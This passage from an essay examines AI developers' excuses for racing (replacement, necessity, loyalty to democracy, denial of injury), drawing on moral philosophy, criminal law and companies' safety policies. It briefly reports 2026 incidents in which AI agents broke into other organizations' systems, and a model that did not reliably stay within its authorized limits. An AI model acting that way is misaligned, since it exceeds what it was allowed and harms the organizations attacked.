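The entrant is half as dangerous as its rivals have become, but its entry has still slightly increased the overall risk. Entry leaves the overall risk unchanged when the rivals' risk is about 11.7%, because 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 11.7% is almost exactly 10%.

More generally, let q be the probability that the entrant leads, s its own risk, r the rivals' risk without it and r′ their risk after it enters. Entry reduces the total risk when

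q(r − s) > (1 − q)(r′ − r).

The left side is the benefit of having a safer leader, multiplied by the chance of getting one. The right side is the harm done by hurrying the rivals, multiplied by the chance that one of them leads anyway. In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 percentage points and the right side is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people on Earth, even a difference of 0.2 percentage points in its probability would mean 16 million more deaths in expectation. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called ignoring small chances a mistake in moral mathematics, and argued that a tiny chance matters when the stakes are large enough.

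Small changes to the inputs can also reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Total risk with the entrant |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.2% |
| The entrant leads with probability 0.4 | 9.6% |
| The entrant's own risk is 5% | 9.9% |
| The rivals' risk rises only to 11% | 9.5% |
| The rivals copy the entrant's precautions and their risk falls to 9% | 8.1% |
| The entrant cuts corners to keep up and its own risk rises to 9% | 11.1% |

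The defenders' best reply is that the entrant makes its rivals safer, as Amodei says Anthropic's example does. If the rivals' risk falls from 10% to 9%, entry does good even if the entrant never leads. Defenders would need to show that rivals adopted particular safeguards because of the entrant, and that the good these did outweighed the harm from any hurry it caused. A company that justifies entering by its own carefulness also has to stay careful, because each precaution it drops to keep up makes it more like the rivals whose recklessness was its reason for entering.

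The example also assumes that someone will build the system. Suppose instead that there were a one-in-five chance that nobody would build it without the entrant, and that entry made it certain that someone would. The risk without the entrant would then be 8%, and none of the changes in the table would justify entry.

A company that should never have entered the race may still have good reason to stay, because the rivals it caused to speed up may not slow down if it leaves. In the example, its departure would raise the total risk from 10.2% to 12%. The replacement claim could therefore be false when the founders start the company and true a few years later, partly because of what the company did in between. This means that an executive's argument for staying in the race does not justify the decision to join it.

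Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely enough to settle a difference of a fraction of a percentage point. This uncertainty counts equally against a developer who is confident that its presence reduces the risk and a critic who is sure that it does not. But there may be evidence about some of the inputs. For example, records could show whether a rival moved up a release after the entrant announced its own, or copied one of the entrant's safety tests.

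### Whether the outcome settles the matter

Even if all three premises are true and a company's participation lowers the risk, some people would object that if every company reasoned this way, all of them would build. Glover doubts that asking "What if everyone did that?" helps. He cites David Lyons, who argued that a full description of the act has to include the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise do it. With that fact included, asking what would happen if everyone did it gives the same answer as asking about one person. If the description must leave out what others will do, a country in a nuclear standoff, for example, might conclude that it should disarm, do so alone, and be destroyed.

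In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong, even if it makes no difference by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. In his view, the people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

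For AI, this means that several companies could together be responsible for a catastrophe that none of them could have prevented alone. This supports a demand that they stop or slow down together, but it is less useful to a single company deciding whether to leave while the others stay.

Parfit thought that replacements can matter. He imagined 100 trapped miners whom any four people can save. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people somewhere else. Because someone else would step in, you should leave and save the ten. An AI researcher whose employer could easily replace him might also conclude that he should leave.

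Bernard Williams objected to judging such choices by their outcomes alone, because he thought that each person is specially responsible for their own actions. In his 1973 example, an unemployed chemist called George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous man will take it. Williams granted every premise of the replacement claim and still thought that George could be right to refuse.

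In his other example, a visitor arrives in a South American town as soldiers prepare to shoot twenty captive Indians. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if the visitor shoots one. Williams thought the answer was less obvious than a utilitarian would suppose, but he did not say that the visitor should refuse. In his view, the visitor would lose his integrity if he treated his horror at killing as just another unpleasant feeling to weigh.

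Glover was not convinced. He thought a person could examine his feelings of revulsion, decide that some were mistaken, and keep his integrity. He added that Williams's position depends on a disputed moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. Glover could admire a visitor who could not bring himself to shoot. But he thought a visitor who refused in order to protect his integrity, when shooting would have saved nineteen lives, would care too much about his own virtue.

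Some people refuse even when they think refusing will change nothing. In the mouse experiment, 17.9% of the group members who were certain their choice could not save the mice still turned down the money. A few of them may have misunderstood the rules, as Falk and colleagues acknowledge, but others were probably following a principle. Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison after helping to conceal the company's losses, reached a similar view too late. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

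An AI developer has a weaker case for taking part than Williams's visitor has for shooting. The captives are about to die, and the visitor knows exactly how many he can save. The developer relies on his own estimates of what his rivals will do over several years, and he may become rich if he acts on them. Even someone who would shoot in the visitor's place could reasonably ask for much better evidence before building a system he believes might cause a catastrophe.

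## Necessity as a rationalization and as a legal defense

A developer who cannot show that his work improves the outcome can still say that he has no acceptable choice, an excuse Minor calls the defense of necessity. Kaptein and van Helvoort order this and related excuses by how much choice the speaker admits to having. Some people claim to have only one option ("What can I do? My arm is being twisted"). Others admit that a better option exists but call it unrealistic, like shoppers who say that fair-trade goods cost too much. This second excuse is weaker because the speaker comes close to admitting that he is unwilling to make the sacrifice that behaving well requires.

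An executive who says that competition makes slowing down impossible is claiming to have only one option. If he means that his company would lose its lead by slowing down, he does have another option, but he objects to the consequences.

Minor also tested whether accepting excuses predicts later behavior by surveying 478 students twice about marijuana use, fighting, drunkenness and other minor deviance. The results mostly supported neutralization theory. Accepting excuses was more closely related to later behavior among students who had already broken the norm than among those who had not, which was the opposite of what he expected. If companies are similar, the necessity claim may do more to keep a race going than to start one. But Minor thought the theory should fit minor offenses better than serious ones, which is a reason for caution in applying it to people who may be risking a catastrophe.

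### What a court would ask

Criminal law has a defense with the same name. In *Justification*, Morawetz gives the example of a hiker who shelters in an empty house to survive a sudden ice storm. She could have stayed outside, but the law accepts her choice because trespassing is a lesser evil than dying. Under Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, a person may break a law if he believes he must do so to avoid an evil, and that evil is greater than the one the law was meant to prevent.

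Few American defendants can rely on this wording. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defense, and that the other states restrict it heavily. Here the wording is more useful as a source of questions to ask someone who says he had no choice.

Minor's excuse is closer to duress, the defense of a person who gives in to a threat. Lawyers generally treat duress as an excuse and necessity as a justification. An executive who says that his rivals force him to build is pleading something like duress, although the law reserves duress for pressure that a person of reasonable firmness could not resist. If he says that the world is safer with his company in the race, he is pleading necessity. Morawetz explains that an excuse covers only the person under pressure, so his helpers may still be guilty, whereas nobody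 is to blame for helping with a justified act. On this reasoning, the executive's engineers could rely on his defense if it were necessity, but not if it were duress.

The most famous English case on necessity is *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*. In 1884, after their yacht sank in a storm, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed a boy named Richard Parker in an open boat and ate him. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker was so weak that he would probably have died before them. The England and Wales High Court nevertheless ruled that the killing was murder. "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" asked Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice. He objected that the men's argument left the decision to the person who would profit from it. He also admitted that judges often have to lay down rules they could not keep themselves.

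Many modern statutes are more lenient, and Morawetz notes that most allow the defense even for homicide. They still address Coleridge's objection. According to *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), under the Model Penal Code the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm was the lesser.

An AI developer would therefore have to persuade someone else that he was avoiding a greater harm. He could be mistaken about some facts. Morawetz describes a man who mistakes a rehearsal of *Julius Caesar* for a real stabbing and attacks the actor playing Brutus. The man can still plead necessity if his mistake was reasonable. Similarly, a developer who reasonably overestimated how close a rival was could keep his defense. But he could not choose his own scale of values. The captain of a sinking ship may not let passengers drown to save valuable paintings, however much he loves art, and a developer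 could not decide for himself that coming second is worse than a given chance of killing everyone.

A court might not hear the developer's argument. Courts generally refuse to consider necessity when the weighing of harms depends on a political or moral controversy, as when protesters break the law to oppose a war. Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than a higher risk of catastrophe is such a controversy. Coleridge also excluded acts of war from his ruling because soldiers kill in the service of their country, but a company that decides for itself to race for its country's sake does not have that excuse.

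New York's version of the defense adds the requirement that the harm avoided "clearly" outweigh the harm the law was meant to prevent. A developer who thinks his presence lowers the risk of catastrophe by a percentage point or two would have trouble meeting this test, because such estimates are too rough to show it clearly. The New York defense also covers only emergencies in which the injury is about to occur. If a rival might take the lead in two years, the developer has time to plan and may find a better option than racing.

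The defense also fails if the person knew of a less harmful alternative. Coleridge cited an old legal writer, Dalton, who held that even the victim of a murderous assault must try everything else before he kills. A court would ask the developer whether he had tried alternatives such as a later release, stronger safeguards or an appeal to the government. When he only has to persuade himself, he can compare racing with shutting the company down, decide that shutting down is unacceptable, and ignore the other options.

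A court would also ask who created the emergency. *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils* (DeGirolami, 2009) reports that virtually every American jurisdiction denies the defense to someone who was criminally culpable in creating the conditions that made the act necessary. Many scholars condemn this rule, but DeGirolami defends it for people who created those conditions by purposely, knowingly or recklessly committing a crime. Founding an AI company is not a crime, so the rule could apply to developers only by analogy.

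Morawetz's example of fault is a driver who knowingly takes out a car with bad brakes, swerves to avoid a pedestrian, and hits a shop window. He was right to swerve, but he is still liable for the window. A company that helped start the AI race could likewise be right to stay in it and still be responsible for the danger it helped create. Executives who describe the race as something that happened to them leave out any role their companies had in starting it.

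### Competitor clauses

The necessity claim also appears in the competitor clauses of companies' safety policies, which set out conditions in writing and are therefore easier to examine than a remark in an interview.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that if a model in training proved as capable as one that required its "ASL-3" security standard, "we will pause training until we have implemented" that standard.

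Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. In the July 2026 update of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time*, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

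The policy now contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
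| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they talk about an AI race. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that situation, or when the evidence is unclear. A defendant who pleads necessity must give grounds for an exception to a rule, whereas under Anthropic's policy the duty to delay applies only once the company has good evidence about its competitors.

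Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears, a lone pause that leaves the world less safe, "has not yet arisen". A court that required an emergency would reject the necessity defense for that reason, but Anthropic was writing a policy, which has to deal with situations in advance. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure is more honest if it withdraws the promise beforehand. However, nobody can now hold Anthropic to the old promise when the pressure comes. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic did, and they may copy the exception too.

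Anthropic does not claim that it has no alternative. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should (Anthropic, 2026), and in the July text it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover. So the company has given up only the obligation to pause. This position is more defensible than a claim of necessity, though it leaves the public relying on the company's judgment.

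Anthropic has partly answered Coleridge's question about who should judge. Outside reviewers assess some of its risk reports and publish their disagreements, and at least 200 employees see the full text. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes the judgment calls about what the policy means.

OpenAI's clause, which it announced in April 2025, begins with something a rival has done. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions. It would first

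- rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed,
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment,
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. It is still stricter in some respects than a plain necessity claim, because a rival must already have acted and OpenAI must announce what it is doing, whereas an executive who excuses himself privately meets neither condition.

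Under the third condition, OpenAI would have to show only that lowering its safeguards adds little to an existing danger, whereas the lesser-evil test would require it to show that doing so prevents something worse. Several companies could each meet this condition while together adding a great deal of danger, like the bean-stealing bandits in Glover's example. And if OpenAI only has to stay safer than the rival, the least careful developer sets the minimum for every company that adopts such a clause. Anthropic's stated reason for not pausing alone is that doing so would lead to almost the same outcome.

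### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, both companies slowed down without waiting for their rivals. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI (2026) said that for two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and that it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Each company's AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

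OpenAI restarted the large run at the end of August but paused training of its most capable models again in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

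These decisions refute the claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to slow down. Both companies had an alternative and took it, accepting some loss and with no agreement in place. They also acted after failures that could have brought lawsuits, regulation or a loss of customers, so the pauses may have been good for business. The pauses are weaker evidence that either company would stop over a danger that had not yet caused it embarrassment.

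Defenders can reply that a short pause by a leader does not show that a long halt by one company is possible or useful. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival would still lead by three months after a one-month pause, but it would be eight months behind if it stopped for a year while the rival continued. By then it may have lost the staff, money and influence that made its caution valuable. A short pause can also have a definite purpose, such as repairing a faulty safeguard, whereas a year's halt helps only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer or to negotiate rules.

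This reply also narrows the necessity claim, because a company with a four-month lead could spend up to four months on safety before the argument applies. Anthropic accepts something like this in its promise to delay while it has a significant lead. An executive who invokes the race should therefore be able to say how large he thinks his lead is and how much of it he is willing to give up.

Both companies have also endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They can favor a slower pace for everyone and refuse to slow down much alone without contradicting themselves. But once a company says joint restraint is desirable, its claim to have no alternative depends partly on whether it has tried to bring that restraint about. Its lobbying would be good evidence of whether it has tried. A company has a much better plea of necessity if it pressed for binding limits and failed to get them than if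 it endorsed them in public and opposed them in private.

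## Higher loyalties: the claim that democracies must lead

A developer who admits he could slow down may still say he should not, because something more important than caution depends on his staying ahead. In Sykes and Matza's account, a delinquent reasons similarly when he puts the demands of a smaller group, such as his gang, above those of the larger society.

For AI, the larger society is everyone a catastrophe could reach, and the smaller group is a country or an alliance. Most people exposed to the risk live outside that group and have no vote in it. Some speakers openly put the smaller group first. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on behalf of Anthropic, said that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues more broadly that if authoritarian governments set the frontier, AI is less likely to turn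 out well for their own citizens "or anyone else". On this view, having democracies lead is good for humanity too, so the two loyalties do not conflict.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes self-interested from moral reasons for a country to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. A country might race because winning is in its own interest, but to show that racing is morally right, a speaker has to show that his country's victory would be much better for the world as a whole. A nationalist who thinks he owes foreigners nothing has no norm to neutralize, whereas someone who says he races for everyone's sake accepts a duty to foreigners. A fair test of his sincerity is whether he would give up part of his country's lead to make everyone safer.

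### Amodei's argument in 2024 and 2026

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. He thought AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive "as early as 2026".

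By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, so that researchers can learn to control it. But as Bauschard explains, Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The Indian Express reports that he also wants restrictions on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorized distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's.

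The plan depends on these restrictions. Most estimates put the American lead at about half a year, so slowing down for a year or two would use it up unless China slowed down as well. Anthropic argued in May that tighter export controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as the slowdown Amodei wants.

The claim that democracies must lead may make China less willing to cooperate, even though the last step of Amodei's plan is coordination with authoritarian governments. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times*, which described the plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony".

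### The argument in full

The strongest version of the argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever leads in it decisive power over others.
2. An authoritarian state is trying to get that lead.
3. It could succeed.
4. Its lead would be worse than the added risk of racing.
5. The leader will keep control of what it builds.

If all five are true, democracies should stay ahead even at some cost to safety.

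The belief that AI could give one country decisive power depends on automation. If AI can do most work, including scientific research, a country with much better AI could pull far ahead of others economically and then militarily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

Anthropic gives a more immediate example. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026, can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. This would be serious, but far less than world domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist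 James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from an AI far more intelligent than people. Bauschard adds that AI-driven drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained military units, which a better model does not supply.

Anthropic itself dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and Anthropic expects a continuing contest. But in a continuing contest, a country that falls behind can catch up, so democracies can be more cautious than they could if the first winner kept its lead permanently.

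### What China is trying to do

The evidence that China is racing to AGI is weak. Chan said in written testimony to the House committee on the CCP that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI throughout the economy, including in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing so far. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of China racing to superintelligence in pursuit of lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

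His conclusion is about who tells the story, and a story could be true even if Americans have an interest in telling it. Public statements are also poor evidence about a secret program, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to China's public behavior.

The threat does not depend on the Chinese government wanting AGI, either. Anthropic points out that the government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories trying to reach the frontier of AI. If one of these laboratories succeeded, the government could take over its system even if it had not planned to. Security agencies in Xinjiang already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people. Chan, who doubts that China is pursuing AGI, also says that its military and security agencies have long wanted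 AI for attack and defense.

So there is good evidence that China wants powerful AI and would use it for repression and war, but much less evidence that it is racing to build AGI. The case for urgency depends mostly on that second claim. If China's strength lies in putting today's AI into factories and ministries, a slightly better American model would do little to match it. Anthropic accepts that faster adoption could make up for weaker models.

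### Whether racing makes China race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The table shows the value of each combination of choices to one country.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The country races | 4 | 2 |

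Racing is better in both columns, but if both countries race, each gets 2 when it could have had 3. Only the order of the numbers matters.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because racing is also dangerous for the winner, which might provoke a war or lose control of its AI. Suppose, for illustration, that these dangers reduce the value of racing alone to 2.5 and the value of racing together to 0.5. Each country should then race only if it thinks the other probably will. If p is the probability that the rival races, holding back is worth 3(1 − p), and racing is worth 2.5(1 − p) + 0.5p. Holding back is better when p is below one half.

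The result depends on the numbers. If racing together were still worth 2, the country should race whenever it put the chance of its rival racing above one in five. A defender of racing could therefore doubt that China is racing toward AGI and still think holding back is too risky.

But p also depends on what the country does. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way, so an official who overstates China's ambitions could help make the claim true.

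### How far behind China is

People who disagree about China's aims largely agree on how far its AI models trail American ones. Chan puts the gap at several months or more. Mahmood, who took a more hawkish line before the same committee, puts it at about seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months. If the United States stopped for a year and Chinese laboratories kept up their pace, they would overtake it.

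Chinese laboratories might not keep up their pace, however. ChinaTalk, which compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. Chinese laboratories learn from the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. Mahmood describes part of this as a campaign "to steal and subvert American AI". If he is right, faster American progress also gives China more to steal.

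Slowing down could therefore shrink the lead less than people expect. Suppose China gains six months of progress by following closely, and American companies hold their models back six months longer to test them. Chinese laboratories would then lose about six months' worth of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Restricting how much computing power American companies use would reduce the lead more. ChinaTalk expects that this would use up a chunk of it, but probably not all.

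*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that the real American advantage is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic uses such figures to argue for protecting the lead, but they are also evidence that the United States could give up some of it for safety.

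Parrack considers several ways a deliberate slowdown could go wrong. China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge the gap and fall behind by accident. Nobody has tried such a slowdown, so all these estimates are forecasts. Still, they support the claim that China could take the lead if the United States stopped for long, but not that it would if American companies took a few more months over each model.

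### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Anthropic's best argument is that AI could remove a limit on repression. Dictators have always needed many people to watch, arrest and imprison the others. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but agree that it is reasonable to fear that superintelligence would make totalitarian rule last. Such a regime could harm people for generations, and they might have no way to remove it.

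Chinese laboratories also appear to be less careful. According to Anthropic, only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), a model from China's DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. These are good reasons to worry about criminals and terrorists using Chinese models, but they are weaker evidence about which country's AI is more likely to escape its makers' control.

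Suppose that racing cuts the chance of authoritarian domination from 20% to 10%, but raises the chance of losing control of AI by three percentage points. Racing is then worthwhile if domination would be at least 30% as bad as losing control. Someone who thought the two equally bad would accept an increase of up to ten percentage points in the chance of losing control.

Some officials might really reason like this. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. An American official may be entitled to prefer death to domination for himself. It is much harder to justify making that choice for people in Brazil or India, who might find a Chinese-led world bad but far better than extinction.

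### Who controls the winner's AI

Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that whichever state builds AI will be able to control it and use it as a weapon. If states can't control AI, the country that builds it first may not gain anything.

Amodei answers that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment means getting AI to do what its makers intend.) His own essay gives reason to doubt this, because he says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

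A better answer is that a lead allows time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do extra work on alignment. Anthropic makes the related point that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions and governments might hesitate to regulate them. This is probably right, and it gives critics who want more caution some reason to want a large American lead.

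Rendall and colleagues reply that the leader has to be willing to use its lead to work on safety. They note that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China to wait while the United States gains an overwhelming advantage. China might prefer to fight, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Even if the plan worked, an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator in the United States, and the world would then have the authoritarian AI that the race was supposed to prevent.

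### When a loyalty sets limits

A boy who refuses to squeal on a friend may get into trouble for his loyalty. An AI developer's loyalty to democracy is harder to judge because it usually justifies what he already wants to do. If that loyalty is warranted, it should also limit his conduct. He should give up profitable activities that harm democracy, and he should not use the cause to excuse risks it does not require.

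American officials do badly on this test. In June 2026, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, this would justify any risk. Yet the same administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (Jenkins, 2026) argues that a government that relaxes export controls to accommodate business must explain whose interests it is serving.

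An official could reply that selling chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers, or helps secure a trade deal. These may be good reasons, but an official who gives them is treating the lead as one goal among several. If the government can give up some of the lead for commercial reasons, it can also do so for safety.

Anthropic does better, though some of its loyalty to democracy also serves its business. It supports tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, and Karpf notes that the company boasts of a $30 trillion market. This support is therefore weak evidence that it would put democracy before profit. Turning away paying customers for national security reasons would be stronger evidence.

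The more important question is whether loyalty to democracy ever makes Anthropic slow down. In principle, it should. If democracies can safely slow down by the length of their lead, the need to stay ahead of China doesn't excuse rushing while that lead is still months long. Amodei's second essay proposes a firmer limit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

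Most of these limits depend on Congress or on other companies, so Anthropic's own conduct will be better evidence than its proposals. If the lead over China grew to the 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, and the company still released models as fast as its American rivals did, its fear of China could not explain the hurry.

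## Denial of injury when harm is uncertain, future and hard to trace

A developer who believes that his work hurts nobody does not need to point to a rival to excuse it. Sykes and Matza thought that a delinquent may judge whether an act is wrong by whether it has clearly hurt anyone, and that he can interpret this in his own favor. He may see a gang fight, for instance, as a duel between willing parties that concerns nobody else. Respectable people often excuse small matters such as truancy and pranks on the same grounds, so he is extending an exception they already make.

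Denial of the victim, a related technique, is easier when the victim is absent or abstract. Sykes and Matza reasoned that norms guide a person only when something brings them to mind, and such a victim is less likely to do that. The world's population is about as abstract as a victim can be, but it includes the developer and his family, which gives him a reason for caution that a burglar lacks. Sharing the danger does not entitle him to impose it on others, just as being in the car does not entitle a drunk driver to endanger other people. Unlike the members of a gang, most of the people the developer endangers never agreed to take part.

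An AI catastrophe is uncertain, would be in the future, and might be impossible to trace to one company. Each of these features makes a different denial plausible.

### "Nothing has happened"

*Enough predictions* (Scribner 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismisses people who predict an AI catastrophe because "their track record is horrible". Their predictions that gave an early date have all been wrong so far.

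An uneventful record is weak evidence against the risk of a rare disaster. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one. Someone who initially thought a 1% annual risk and no risk equally likely should, after those ten years, still give the 1% risk a probability of about 47%.

The record also comes from weaker systems than the ones people worry about. According to Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. So people who fear a future catastrophe and people who don't would both expect none to have happened yet.

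*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Forecasters can check predictions about these smaller losses and may learn something from the results about the larger ones. Some small accidents are now on record, because AI agents broke into several organizations in 2026.

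### "It will be solved by then"

A joyrider's excuse that he is only borrowing a car depends on his returning it. A developer who expects researchers to make AI safe before it becomes dangerous is also relying on something that has yet to happen. His excuse is stronger if he can say who is working on the problem, how he will know they have solved it, and what he will do if they are late. The claim that he is in a race makes the last question hard to answer, because it is a reason not to wait for them.

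In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he believes deeply "in our ability to prevail". He wrote the essay to map out the risks and insisted on facing them without illusions, so this hope is not a denial of injury. It would become one if he, or someone who works for him, treated it as a reason to skip a precaution.

His more recent statements are harder to classify. When a CNN interviewer asked him in September how likely AI was to kill everyone, he declined to give a single figure. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* quotes him as saying the chance is "very low" if the industry takes the right paths and could be higher than 10% if it takes the wrong ones.

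Splitting the estimate in this way is useful, because it shows what people could do to reduce the risk. It does not make the risk any smaller. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% on the right path and 30% on the wrong one, and the industry had a 30% chance of taking the wrong one, the overall chance would be

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 30% = 9.7%.

Almost all of this risk comes from the wrong path, so a listener who remembers only that the risk is very low if everyone behaves well has forgotten most of it.

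### "Our model added little"

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. It is sensible to measure this before releasing a model, because withholding the model achieves little if a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a rival's product.

The baseline for marginal risk changes with every release. Suppose that terrorists with textbooks and search engines have a 1% chance of carrying out a certain kind of attack. Ten companies then release models one after another, and each raises the chance by 0.2 percentage points. Every company can truthfully report that it added little, but the chance has tripled to 3%. Parfit would hold the companies jointly responsible. A company that reports its marginal risk should therefore also compare the risk after its release with the risk if nobody had released a model.

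Some harms can be traced. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely backed by the Chinese state, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). A company that runs its model on its own servers can sometimes detect misuse like this. It is much harder to trace an attack that used a downloaded model, or to determine which company pushed the others to rush and become careless.

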